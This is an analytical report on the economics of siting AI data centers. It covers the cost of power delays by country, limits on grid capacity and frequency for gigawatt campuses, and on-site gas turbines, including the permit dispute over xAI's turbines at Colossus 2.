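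Computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of the capital cost according to Bank of America, or about 70 percent according to Epoch AI. Its price is similar everywhere, so countries can compete only on the remaining 20 to 30 percent, which includes about 1 percent for land. India has much lower construction and labor costs than the United States but still ranks below it because its projects take longer.

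*The economics behind data center growth* (2025), by the economic consultancy CRA, also concludes that generating capacity and energy may be a relatively small factor. It assumes a capital cost of $12 million per megawatt, about a third of Epoch's estimate for an AI data center. With more expensive equipment, electricity's share of the cost would be even smaller.

### Time to power by country

The last column of this table applies the 6 percent discount rate to each country's lead or lag relative to the United States. It leaves out every other difference between the countries.

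| | Months from approval to first chips | Compared with the United States | Effect of time alone on value |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE (before the Iran war) | 22 | 2 months faster | +1.0% |
| United States | 24 | | |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 10 months slower | −4.7% |
| South Korea | 40 | 16 months slower | −7.5% |
| Germany | 42 | 18 months slower | −8.4% |

Most of the other countries fall between two and three years. In the full ranking, which includes all costs and taxes, the UAE comes first, the United States second and Germany last. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If they took nine months less, the United States would overtake the UAE. India would rise from fifth to second if its projects took a year less. Its new tax holiday for foreign data center operators could have a similar effect, since it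 might save a 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars.

The UAE's total advantage over the United States is 3.5 percent, but a two-month lead accounts for only about one percentage point of that. The rest must come from other inputs, such as taxes, or from the model's whole-year discounting. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* independently compared the two countries, also for a 100 MW site, and found similar total costs, with energy cheaper in the United States. It did not model differences in grid connection times for large sites. GovAI suggests that American companies may be interested in the UAE for subsidies, business opportunities, or a hedge against delays at home.

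In Britain, price may matter more than time. Industrial electricity there costs about three times as much as in America, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Since losses in the model rise in proportion to the price, tripling it would cost an American data center about $880 million, or 9 percent of its value. That is nearly twice the effect of Britain's ten-month lag. The comparison is rough, because a large data center may get a better rate than the average factory, and the British government has promised discounts in selected areas. A year's delay still outweighs a doubling of the price, but prices in some countries differ by more than that.

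Canada and Finland raise a different problem for the model. A year's delay in the United States would put both countries ahead of it, so they must be less than 5.5 percent behind. Yet most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and neither Canada nor Finland is known to have a site near a gigawatt. Developers might all choose the best location even when its lead is this small, but the model alone cannot explain such a concentration.

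### How reliable are the timelines?

The model starts counting after the site search and the early land permits and planning, which are hard to compare because companies seldom publish the dates. Leaving out these stages can understate a project's length by years. The data center company Colt needed six years to open a site in Mumbai after buying the land, while the model uses about three and a half years for Colt's projects in Mumbai and Chennai. The model cannot show whether land and planning take longest in the countries that are already slow, but if they do, the true gaps are wider than those in the table.

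The American estimate has the best evidence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues started from Epoch's records of 20 American sites, some of them unfinished. Sites with on-site power took an average of 13 months from announcement or land clearing to the first operating phase, and those that relied on the grid took 25. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because grid queues have grown and Epoch may have picked unusually fast projects. The table uses the average of the two, 24 months. Without the adjustment, the average would be 19 months, and the United States would be faster than the UAE.

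The researchers have only moderate-to-low confidence in the estimates for other countries, which mix completed projects with announced ones and rely on their judgment of how much weight each deserves. The UAE figure comes largely from Epoch's forecast for Stargate UAE. That campus was still not running in mid-November, but it would match the estimate if its first chips started by March 2027. Even then, one flagship project backed by two governments is a weak guide to how long an ordinary Emirati data center would take.

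### The price of a chip-hour

The assumed rental price affects the results more than location does. A 5 percent rise in revenue increases the life-cycle value by about 8.5 percent, because nearly all the extra revenue is profit. A rise of just over 2 percent would therefore match the UAE's 3.5 percent advantage.

The $10 assumption looks reasonable given recent published prices. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 and $10.85 an hour for two chips of the same generation in late November. But customers often pay less than the advertised price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour for the older H100 in October, about 22 percent of which was discounted in the $2.74 transaction price.

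A much smaller discount could change the model's main comparison. By the model's ratios, an 11 percent drop in revenue, equivalent to a starting price of about $8.90, would make doubled electricity prices as costly as a year's delay. When a data center earns less, a delay loses less money, but the electricity bill stays the same. Speed therefore matters most when computing power is scarce and expensive, as it is now.

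The model also assumes the same revenue in every country. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked Google's and Amazon's cloud prices in January 2026, prices in most of the countries were within 10 percent of one another, but South Korea's were 23 percent higher. If a Korean data center could earn that premium for years, it would far outweigh a 16-month lag. But the prices were for older chips and for running models rather than training them, and new Korean data centers would probably lower prices there.

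### What other estimates add

Some industry figures suggest that delay does much more damage than in the Carnegie model, where a three-month delay takes less than 2 percent off the value. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled*, citing an industry opinion piece, puts the annual return on a 60 MW AI facility at 17.1 percent if it opens on time, 12.6 percent if it is three months late and 8.8 percent if it is six months late.

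The Carnegie estimate and the industry figures measure different things, but the gap between them also makes sense if the industry figures assume that income lost to delay is never recovered. Suppose an investor spends everything at the start and would earn 17.1 percent a year from four years of level income. Losing the first six months of that income would cut the return to about 9.7 percent. A company that has already bought its chips is in roughly this position, because the chips lose value while it waits for power. The Carnegie model assumes that chips arrive at the end of construction, so its estimate is probably too low for companies that must commit to deliveries in advance.

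Landlords lose much less from a delay than the companies that own the chips. Occam Edge's *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma* estimates from public leases that each month of delay puts about $150 million of a developer's rent at stake per gigawatt. For 100 MW that is $15 million, less than a tenth of the chip revenue in the Carnegie model. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell* cites a regulatory filing in which the developer QTS paid $55.1 million to speed up a project by four months, or nearly $14 million a month. At Occam Edge's rate, that is the rent on about 90 MW, though the comparison is loose without the size of the project.

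### Two British withdrawals

In October 2026 Microsoft withdrew as anchor tenant of a planned 50 MW data center in Loughton, near London. An anchor tenant commits in advance to use most of a site. *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that the developer, Nscale, had expected to open in early 2027, but grid officials told it not to expect power until the 2030s. At the model's discount rate, a three-year delay would reduce a data center's value by about 16 percent, which would still leave a valuable project. But a tenant needs computing power by a certain date and can look for it elsewhere, so a long delay can end the deal rather than only reduce the project's value.

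OpenAI gave the cost of energy as one reason for pausing Stargate UK in April 2026. It said it would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) adds that the regulatory complaint concerned copyright. The plan was for 8,000 GPUs at first and up to 31,000 later, fewer than in a single building at Abilene.

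The explanation fits Britain's high electricity prices, but OpenAI had other reasons to cut back. It was preparing to go public and reining in its spending, and Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project* connects the pause to a wider change in its investment strategy. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company apparently announced the project without visiting a key site, which an earlier investigation had found to be a scaffolding yard. OpenAI may never have been close to building there, whatever the price of power. Loughton is better evidence because Nscale had a tenant, an opening date and a specific obstacle.

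### From 100 MW to a gigawatt

Most costs grow in proportion to computing capacity, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the financial analysis to be similar for a gigawatt campus. On that basis, delaying the campus by a year would cost about $5.4 billion.

The timelines are harder to scale up to a gigawatt. On-site turbines shorten the wait in half of the model's cases, but they work best for sites of a few hundred megawatts. At a gigawatt, reliability is harder to achieve and few contractors have experience. The gaps between countries are also wider for large projects than in the table. A 720 MW data center in Northumberland, England, is due to begin operating in 2030 and to be finished in 2036, nine years after work starts. Epoch forecasts that the first phase of Stargate UAE, with 1.4 GW of facility power, will take about two and a half years.

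Even in Texas, developers of the largest campuses don't always choose the earliest date. Joulent and the oil company Chevron are planning a 2.67 GW campus in West Texas for Microsoft. Microsoft requires power 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of outages a year. Joulent's chief executive said in Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) that the extra engineering delayed the first power from 2027 to 2028. Unreliable power, like a late start, would leave the chips idle, and could do so repeatedly over the life of the campus.

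## Can a middle power's grid supply a gigawatt at one site?

The Carnegie model assumes that every country can supply the power eventually. People who doubt this usually cite grid size, which can mean any of three limits. A country may generate too little electricity in total. It may generate enough over the year but have nothing to spare when demand is highest. Or it may have spare power stations but lack the lines and substations to deliver a gigawatt to one place.

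### Total generation

In late 2025, Epoch AI expected AI data centers in the United States to need a total of 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. It compared 30 GW with the average power that several countries generated in 2024. The last column of the table shows Epoch's percentages divided by 30, which is the share of each country's average generation that a 1 GW campus would need.

| | 30 GW as a share of average generation | 1 GW as a share of average generation |
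|---|---|---|
| China | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| United States | 5% | 0.2% |
| Japan | 25% | 0.8% |
| France | 50% | 1.7% |
| United Kingdom | 90% | 3% |

Canada and South Korea each generate roughly 70 GW on average, so a gigawatt would be about 1.5 percent of either country's generation. A campus with a gigawatt of IT power would take around 4 percent of average British generation, including overhead.

None of these shares is prohibitive. The 30 GW column helps explain why no middle power can soon copy the whole American buildout, but not why none of them has even one gigawatt campus.

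Texas, whose grid is almost separate from the rest of the country's, shows that a gigawatt campus doesn't need a continent-sized grid. The state has 15 of the 99 sites in Epoch's census, including Abilene. Its record demand, as of 2025, was 85.5 GW. South Korea's record is higher, at more than 95 GW, and French demand can exceed the Texan record in a cold winter. The comparison is imperfect because Abilene started with on-site gas turbines, so the grid did not have to supply everything at once.

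### Spare capacity at peak

Grid operators worry most about peak demand, which annual averages don't show. Demand usually peaks on a few winter evenings or summer afternoons, and an AI campus normally runs through them, so a gigawatt campus adds close to a gigawatt to the peak. The country needs that much dependable generation on top of what everyone else uses, plus a reserve for breakdowns. Wind and solar farms count for only part of their nominal capacity because they may produce little during the peak.

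France exported about 89 terawatt-hours more electricity than it imported in 2024, an average of 10 GW, which is enough for several campuses. But many French homes have electric heating, so much of the surplus can disappear on a cold evening. Alberta, a Canadian province with its own electricity market, has less spare capacity. In June 2025 its grid operator limited new large loads to 1,200 MW in total for the next few years, although developers had asked for more than 16,000 MW.

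Parts of the United States are short of capacity too. PJM Interconnection runs the country's largest grid, which serves 67 million people between Washington and Chicago. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. In the study's worst case, PJM could expect supply shortages on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times what its planning criterion allows. American planners usually aim for no more than one such day in ten years.

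Even so, two of the world's four largest AI campuses, New Carlisle and Prometheus, are in PJM's territory, which may be heading for a shortage. A region evidently doesn't need a comfortable margin at peak demand to host such campuses, at least for the first few gigawatts.

### Lines and substations

Current heats a power line, so each line has a maximum current it can carry safely. The power it delivers also depends on the voltage. For an ordinary three-phase line, the relationship is approximately:

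power = √3 × voltage × current

Supplying a gigawatt requires about 1,400 amperes at 400 kilovolts (kV), the highest voltage on the main British and French networks. At 132 kV it requires about 4,400 amperes, far more than a normal line can carry. A gigawatt campus therefore has to connect to the highest-voltage network, which reaches far fewer places than the local grid.

The connection also needs spare equipment, because operators plan for the failure of any one component. If two lines feed a gigawatt campus, each must be able to carry the full gigawatt. A substation with 500 MW transformers needs three, so that two remain when one fails.

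The strongest American lines could serve several campuses. Epoch AI reports that corridors with two 765 kV circuits carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances. China, India and the European Union have also built high-capacity direct-current lines, some of which carry more than 10 GW. But existing customers already use much of these lines' rated capacity.

Large amounts of spare power at one location are rare even in the United States. The best of the underused gas plants in Epoch's 23-site design had only about 800 MW to spare. In 2024 John Ketchum, head of the utility NextEra, said that some sites could readily support a gigawatt but that 5 GW would "take some work". Around the same time IFP, an American think tank, expected developers to spread their clusters over several campuses because delivering gigawatts to one place would be difficult. Microsoft has since done this. Several companies have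 also passed a gigawatt at a single site, though nobody has yet reached 5 GW.

A large load can also reduce the power that operators allow on nearby lines. If a campus that uses most of the output of nearby wind farms suddenly disconnects, that output flows through the lines to the rest of the grid and may overload them. ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads* explains that the Texas grid operator has lowered its limits on some groups of lines for this reason, which in effect forces generators behind those lines to produce less.

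### What happens when a gigawatt disconnects?

Supply and demand on a grid must match from second to second. If a gigawatt of load disappears, power stations briefly produce too much, and the surplus energy makes their turbines and generators spin faster. The grid's frequency, normally 50 or 60 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz), rises with their speed. Control systems then cut output until supply matches demand again. If the frequency rises too far first, generators disconnect to protect themselves, which can leave the grid short of power.

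The initial speed of the rise depends on how much energy the spinning machines store:

rise in Hz per second = normal frequency × lost load ÷ (2 × stored energy)

On a large 50 Hz grid with 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, losing a gigawatt of demand raises the frequency by 50 × 1 ÷ (2 × 200), or 0.125 Hz, in the first second, which gives power stations and batteries time to respond. On a small island grid with 25 gigawatt-seconds, the same loss raises the frequency by 1 Hz in the first second, and the operator has very little time to respond.

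*ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs* (Conto, 2025) describes how faults near Odessa, Texas, cut the state's load by about 1,600 MW in December 2022. Oil and gas facilities made up the largest share of the lost load, and data centers and other large electronic loads only about a tenth. The grid's frequency rose to 60.235 Hz and took twelve and a half minutes to return to 60 Hz. If the rise were proportional to the lost load, losing one gigawatt would have raised the frequency by about 0.15 Hz.

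The largest single loss is the biggest generator or load whose sudden disconnection grid operators prepare for. The figures below cover different things, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Grid | Size of loss | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1,000 MW | Load that one fault may cut off directly, for projects that applied from June 2025 |
| Texas | 3,200 MW | All load lost after one fault; still a proposed planning rule in June 2026 |
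| Great Britain | 1,800 MW | Supply lost after one rare but credible fault |
| Island of Ireland | 500 MW | The largest single sources of supply, which are cables from Britain |

The Texas figures come from *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid. The lower limit is a response to larger requests from developers. The largest request ERCOT knew of in 2022 was for 1 GW, but by 2024 it was regularly receiving requests for 2 to 4 GW, according to its *PGRR Comments* (2024). If a campus that size had only one connection point, a single fault could disconnect all of it.

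The British and Irish figures are for lost supply, which makes the frequency fall, whereas losing a campus would make it rise. A grid that can handle one kind of loss can't necessarily handle the other. After losing a load, the operator needs power stations that can reduce output quickly, and few may be running on a windy night with low demand. Still, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea all have reactors of more than a gigawatt, so their operators have long experience with disturbances of this size. In Ireland, where peak demand is about 7 GW, a gigawatt campus would be twice the largest loss that operators now face.

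### The Virginia event of July 2026

Many data centers can disconnect at the same moment, which can cause a larger sudden drop in demand than losing a single campus. On 22 July 2026, nearly 3.9 GW of data centers in northern Virginia switched from the grid to their own backup generators after a routine disturbance on a transmission line. PJM (2026) described it as the largest event of its kind in PJM's history and said such events posed "serious threats" to the grid's reliability and safety.

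The data centers disconnected to protect their equipment. A fault on a power line makes the voltage dip over a wide area for a fraction of a second. Computing equipment is sensitive to these dips, so its owners program it to disconnect when the voltage drops. Utility Dive cites an engineering firm's warning that data centers drawing thousands of megawatts can disconnect together in response to the same dip.

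McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, reported that more than 3 GW had gone offline, about 3 percent of PJM's demand at the time. The head of Ting Labs, which has 1.4 million electrical sensors, said the grid took about ten minutes to stabilize fully. His customers noticed flickering lights and noises from their refrigerators. PJM kept the grid running, but PJM (2026) reports that this was the third measurable event in two years and that its head of system operations called such behavior "unsustainable".

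PJM could absorb the loss partly because it belongs to a much larger grid that covers most of eastern North America. The same loss in Texas would have exceeded the 3,200 MW that ERCOT considers safe. In Great Britain, it would have been nearly a tenth of peak demand.

Texas could face a similar problem. Cheng (2026), in *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, simulated faults at 147 points on the grid with about 20 GW of large loads connected. Four groups of loads could each lose between 5.4 and 6.0 GW after a single fault. At the time, each group was using less than 3.2 GW. In *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026), ERCOT warns that it may have to restrict the groups if their use reaches that level.

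Dividing a gigawatt among ten nearby sites would not remove the danger, because one voltage dip could reach them all. The sites would have to be far apart or able to stay connected through the dip. For a small country, the total computing load in one region may therefore be a tighter limit than the size of any one campus.

### Japan's divided grid

Judged by total generation alone, Japan should be able to supply a gigawatt more easily than any other middle power discussed here. But its electricity system is divided into regional ones. Ten utilities grew up with separate territories, and each built its power stations and lines mainly to serve its own customers.

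Japan's grid also runs at two frequencies, 50 Hz in the east and 60 Hz in the west, because in the 1890s Tokyo's electricity company bought German generators and Osaka's bought American ones. Power can cross between the two regions only through converter stations, which change it to direct current and back. An expansion in 2021 raised the stations' capacity to 2.1 GW, less than 2 percent of national peak demand. Another expansion, to 3 GW, is due by March 2028.

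After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami shut down the Fukushima reactors and many other power stations, Tokyo's utility had to impose rolling blackouts. Western Japan had power to spare, but the converters linking it to the east could carry only about 1 GW.

Hokkaido, the northern island, is even more isolated. Its open land and good wind might attract a developer, but its peak demand is only about 5 GW and its cables to the main island carry 900 MW. A gigawatt campus would raise the island's peak demand by about a fifth, and if it suddenly disconnected, the surplus power could exceed what the cables can carry away. In September 2018, an earthquake shut down a coal plant that was supplying about half of Hokkaido's power. The grid's frequency collapsed, and the whole island lost electricity.

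The Tokyo region's peak demand is close to 60 GW, so a gigawatt campus would add less than 2 percent to it. Tokyo and the neighboring Tohoku region, which share a frequency, form a grid of roughly 70 GW. The western regions form another grid of about 90 GW. Japan has two grids that are each about the size of Texas's, plus small ones in Hokkaido and Okinawa.

The divisions in Japan's grid therefore restrict where a gigawatt campus could go but don't rule one out. They are a bigger problem for a developer who wants cheap land and spare power far from the cities, as in Texas and Louisiana. The spare generating capacity may be in one region and the demand in another, with only a few gigawatts of transmission capacity between them.

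### The Abu Dhabi objection

Abu Dhabi's proposal for a 5 GW campus suggests that a small grid is not a decisive obstacle. At full capacity, the campus could consume as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). That implies national demand of about 20 GW. The first phase alone, with 1.4 GW of facility power, would equal about 7 percent of that demand. A 1.4 GW campus in Britain would equal a smaller share of national demand, around 4 or 5 percent.

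The UAE also has experience with large generating units. Each of the four reactors at its Barakah nuclear plant produces about 1.4 GW, as much as the first phase of the campus would need. Epoch AI mentions an aluminium smelter that uses 1.6 GW in Bahrain, an even smaller Gulf state. That is a very large load for a country of its size, but the smelter has its own power stations, so it doesn't depend on the national grid for all its power.

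The objection is strong but has two weaknesses. First, the campus is still mostly a plan, so nobody has yet seen how the Emirati grid copes with even the first gigawatt. Second, the other 4 GW will probably be dispersed, which would make it easier to connect, although Reuters' sources attribute the likely dispersal to Iranian attacks, not the grid.

Second, the UAE plans to build new power plants for the project, so today's demand understates the size of the grid that will serve it. This further weakens grid size as an explanation, since a country can add generation along with the load. Supplying a gigawatt then depends on whether a government or developer can build a power station and its connections as quickly as the data center, and a large existing grid doesn't guarantee that.

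### Several feeds and equipment that stays connected

The simplest way to avoid losing a whole campus at once is to give it more than one grid connection. The Texas rule allows a 2 GW campus if no single fault would directly cut off more than 1,000 MW. It counts the loss of two circuits on the same towers as one fault, so the connections need separate routes. Separate routes cost more, and the site has to be near more than one suitable line or substation.

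The campus also needs power supplies and control settings that let it ride through voltage dips, because several feeds don't help when a dip makes the equipment disconnect by itself. PJM has proposed to require this of all computing loads of 50 MW or more from January 2027, with a year for existing sites to comply. It says the standards would have reduced the effects of the July event if the data centers had followed them. Utility Dive reports that Texas has approved similar rules, but Huang notes that they exempt most existing sites and many planned for the near future.

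When a group of loads could exceed 3,200 MW, ERCOT proposes to look first for a transmission upgrade costing less than $200 million. If it finds none, it may limit how much power a new campus can take, or restrict the loads in daily operation. The threshold depends on assumptions about the rest of the grid, and ERCOT (2025) used 2,600 MW in October 2025. A middle power with a smaller grid would probably need a lower threshold and might reach it with fewer campuses.

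### Batteries

Batteries at the campus can supply the computers during a voltage dip, so that the load on the grid stays steady. Larger batteries can power the campus for the few hours when demand is highest. Replacing a gigawatt for four hours takes 4 gigawatt-hours of storage, which the owner can recharge overnight.

Batteries elsewhere on the grid can absorb some of the surplus after a load disconnects. ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) says they provided 582 MW of room for this in one of its studies. ERCOT also considered a new service that would pay suppliers to reduce output very quickly, but Huang reports that it would not be effective against the largest losses of load. Equipment that keeps the data centers connected looks like the better investment.

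### Flexible demand

Norris and colleagues' estimate of 76 GW of room on the American grid assumes that data centers give up about 0.25 percent of their annual energy. A campus could do this by shutting down for 22 hours a year or by using a quarter less power for 88 hours.

The cost would be small compared with that of a delay. At the starting prices in the Carnegie model, a full gigawatt campus would earn about $24 billion a year, so losing 0.25 percent would cost roughly $60 million a year, or about $720 million over twelve years. Opening a year late would cost $5.4 billion. A campus that switched to batteries or backup generators could avoid most of the loss. But some customers, like Microsoft in West Texas, want power almost without interruption.

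A later trial supports the idea, but on a much smaller scale. In Phoenix, Arizona, in 2025, the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of a 256-GPU cluster by 25 percent for three hours. A single building at Abilene has about 200 times as many GPUs. Rules for flexible loads are developing faster than the trials. A 2025 Texas law requires new loads of 75 MW or more to reduce their use in grid emergencies. In November 2026, several American grid operators sent federal regulators plans for flexible loads and for customers who bring their own generating capacity, as Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

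The 76 GW is a national total, and the calculation leaves out the limits of individual lines. Epoch, describing the same approach, expects data centers to cut their use 1 to 5 percent of the time, or about 90 to 440 hours a year. That is considerably more than 22 hours, although many of those cuts could be partial.

Middle powers could use flexible demand too. The American estimate equals about a tenth of US peak demand. If the same proportion held in Great Britain, where demand peaks at about 45 GW, the grid would have room for 4 or 5 GW of flexible data centers. This is only a rough guide, because the result depends on how sharp the peaks are and how long they last. Cold, windless spells in Europe can last for days, much longer than a typical summer afternoon peak. Flexibility at peak mainly frees generating capacity, so a British developer would still need a substation that can deliver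 a gigawatt for the rest of the year.

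## Does natural gas explain where the campuses are?

A developer who can't get a gigawatt from the grid can generate it on site, usually with gas turbines. The United States produces more natural gas than any other country, and its gas is far cheaper than gas in Europe or East Asia. That could explain where the campuses are if developers care about the price of fuel. But if they use turbines mainly to start sooner, as they may, a middle power could run campuses in much the same way on imported gas.

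### How on-site generation works

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air, and the hot exhaust spins blades that drive a generator. In an open-cycle plant, the exhaust then escapes through a stack. A combined-cycle plant first uses the exhaust to boil water for a steam turbine, so it generates about 50% more electricity from the same gas. Combined-cycle plants take years to build, so developers in a hurry choose open-cycle turbines.

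Developers also tend to choose small turbines. SpaceXAI's Colossus campuses use many Titan 130 turbines, which produce 16.5 MW each and can arrive on a trailer. Supplying a gigawatt would take 61 of them. Aeroderivative turbines, adapted from aircraft engines, typically produce 30 to 50 MW. The largest models produce hundreds of megawatts but need permanent foundations, and buyers have to join the manufacturer's waiting list. SpaceXAI has ordered five of these, totaling 1,900 MW, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy data firm Cleanview.

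A gigawatt of turbines burns roughly 5 million cubic meters of gas a day, so the site has to be near a large pipeline. The owner normally also needs an air permit, because turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog.

A campus without a grid connection also needs spare turbines. Suppose each turbine produces 50 MW and is available 95 percent of the time, and breakdowns are independent. Twenty turbines could supply a gigawatt, but all twenty would be available only 36 percent of the time. With 24, the campus would still be short of power for about 52 hours a year. It would take 28, or 40 percent more than the minimum, to reach the 99.999 percent reliability that Microsoft wants in West Texas. These estimates are optimistic, because a fault in a shared pipeline could stop every turbine at once.

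Once the grid connection is ready, the owner can keep some turbines as backup and send the rest to another site. In Epoch's records, on-site power gives an average head start of a year.

### Colossus in Memphis

The first Colossus followed this sequence closely. Utilities told xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, that a connection would take years. The company rented mobile generators and switched on its first chips in September 2024, about four months after the generators arrived. Cleanview contrasts this with waits of more than five years in parts of PJM's territory. Aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at the peak, although the permit covered only 15. The site later got an estimated 300 MW from the grid, and by May 2026 the company had cut the turbines to 12, totaling about 198 MW. The site also has batteries that can supply about 120 MW.

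Colossus 2 had no utility power in May 2026. The data center has only a small gas line, so its electricity comes from turbines on the site of a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state border. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 first gigawatt datacenter* adds that the first Colossus had met strong opposition in Tennessee, and that a local business group had promised there would be no turbines in Memphis.

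Land clearing for Colossus 2 began at the end of February 2025, and the first 239 MW of IT power was running by 19 October. SemiAnalysis calculates that xAI built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months at Abilene. Gas can't explain all of that lead, because the Abilene site also started with on-site turbines. xAI saved time by putting its chips in an existing warehouse.

Gaffney reported in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that the Southaven plant had about 1,775 MW of capacity by July 2026. Colossus 2 needed only about 1,100 to 1,300 MW in June, including cooling. The extra capacity gave the campus a reserve and room to expand.

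### The permit dispute

Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that it didn't need air permits for the turbines. Each one sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months, so the regulator considered them mobile and temporary. State officials counted 46 turbines in May 2026, 60 in June and 69 in July.

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act in April 2026, arguing that the company was running a power plant without a permit. In May the NAACP asked the court for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, and xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, saying that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security.

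The court denied the Justice Department's request on 19 October and xAI's motion to dismiss on 30 October. Stan (2026) explains in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that Judge Debra Brown accepted that the regulator had told xAI the turbines were exempt, but ruled that this didn't bind the court. She wrote that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted. The case continues, and xAI has not had to stop the turbines.

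The NAACP seeks pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 69 turbines as one violation, the maximum would be about $8.6 million a day. Anthropic alone pays SpaceXAI $1.25 billion a month for computing power at the two campuses, or about $41 million a day. A company in that position may find it worthwhile to risk a fine to open early, though an order to stop the turbines would be much more damaging.

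SpaceXAI also has a permit, issued in March 2026, for 41 permanent turbines with about 1.2 GW of capacity. Environmental groups have appealed the permit. The company agreed in July to remove the temporary turbines in stages, but the newest can stay until July 2027.

In this case, speed came from lenient regulation as well as from gas. A developer who had waited for the permanent permit could not have run turbines until March 2026, five months after the first chips came online.

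### Gas prices and the Iran war

On 19 October 2026, gas cost $28.91 per million British thermal units (Btu) in Europe and $30.01 in Japan and South Korea, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *World Pays $29 for Natgas, Henry Hub $3, Appalachia $1. Here's Why* (2026). The price at Henry Hub in Louisiana, the American benchmark, was about $3.06. A few days earlier, the price in Appalachia's gas fields had been as low as $1.06.

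The price gap is so wide because gas is hard to ship. Exporters have to cool it into liquefied natural gas (LNG), and American export plants can handle only part of the country's production. The rest stays in the domestic market, even when foreign buyers would pay more. Kennedy (2026), in *US LNG's nine-figure windfall*, puts the profit on one American cargo sold in Europe in late October at $100 million.

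The Iran war widened the gap. It damaged LNG export plants in the Gulf, and shipments through the Strait of Hormuz remained well below their earlier level even after an interim peace agreement in June, according to the IEA's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* (2026). Industry executives who met in Bangkok in September didn't expect normal shipping to resume soon, according to *Gas Outlook Monthly* (Gas Outlook, 2026). In the United States, by contrast, the Henry Hub gas price averaged $2.93 from June to August, lower than a year earlier, according to Enerdata's *US Henry Hub gas prices declined by 6% despite record summer heat* (2026).

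European gas prices are volatile. They passed €100 per megawatt-hour in the last week of October and fell to €88.19 on 4 November (Petroni, 2026, *EU Gas Market Braces for U.S. Moves*). Even the lower price is about $29 per million Btu.

### The fuel bill for a gigawatt

A gigawatt used continuously for a year is 8.76 million megawatt-hours (MWh). The fuel bill depends on the price of gas and on the heat rate, the amount of fuel that the plant burns for each MWh:

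annual fuel bill = 8.76 million MWh × heat rate × gas price

A typical combined-cycle plant has a heat rate of 7 million Btu per MWh, and a good open-cycle turbine has a heat rate of 9 million. Many small trailer-mounted turbines burn more than that. The table uses prices from 19 October, plus a hypothetical price of $10 to represent a calmer market abroad.

| Gas price per million Btu | Fuel bill at 7 million Btu per MWh | Fuel bill at 9 million Btu per MWh |
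|---|---|---|
| $3.06 (United States) | $188 million | $241 million |
| $10 (hypothetical) | $613 million | $788 million |
| $28.91 (Europe) | $1,773 million | $2,279 million |
| $30.01 (Japan and South Korea) | $1,840 million | $2,366 million |

A Japanese or Korean campus would therefore pay $1.7 billion to $2.1 billion more per year than an American one. A campus with a gigawatt of IT power needs extra electricity for cooling, but its chips don't always run at full power, and these two effects roughly cancel out.

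A gigawatt campus costs about $38 billion, of which $26 to $30 billion is computing equipment. If the owner replaces that equipment every four years, it costs roughly $7 billion a year. Buying American gas adds about 3 percent to that yearly cost. Buying gas in Japan or South Korea instead adds a further fifth to a third, which is enough to matter to any developer.

### Price or speed?

Within the United States, the price of gas hardly matters. A campus that paid the Appalachian price instead of the Henry Hub price would save $120 million to $160 million a year, less than 1 percent of the $24 billion that a gigawatt earns at the Carnegie model's starting prices. Doubling the gas price also has little effect in that model, because the turbines run only temporarily.

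In a country that imports gas, the answer depends on how long the turbines run. If they ran for the life of the campus and gas stayed at its October price, the extra fuel cost would be $11 to 14 billion in today's money, based on how the Carnegie model responds to electricity prices. A delay of two to three years would cost as much. A developer would do better to wait for a grid connection, unless the wait was very long or the local grid price was just as high.

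Even at wartime gas prices, a developer in Japan or South Korea would come out more than $1 billion ahead by running on-site turbines for a single year if that let a gigawatt campus open a year earlier. The earlier opening is worth about $5.4 billion. Fuel for the year would cost $1.8 to 2.4 billion in total, and the turbines would add about $1.7 billion, an estimate based on the loss in the Carnegie model when turbine costs double.

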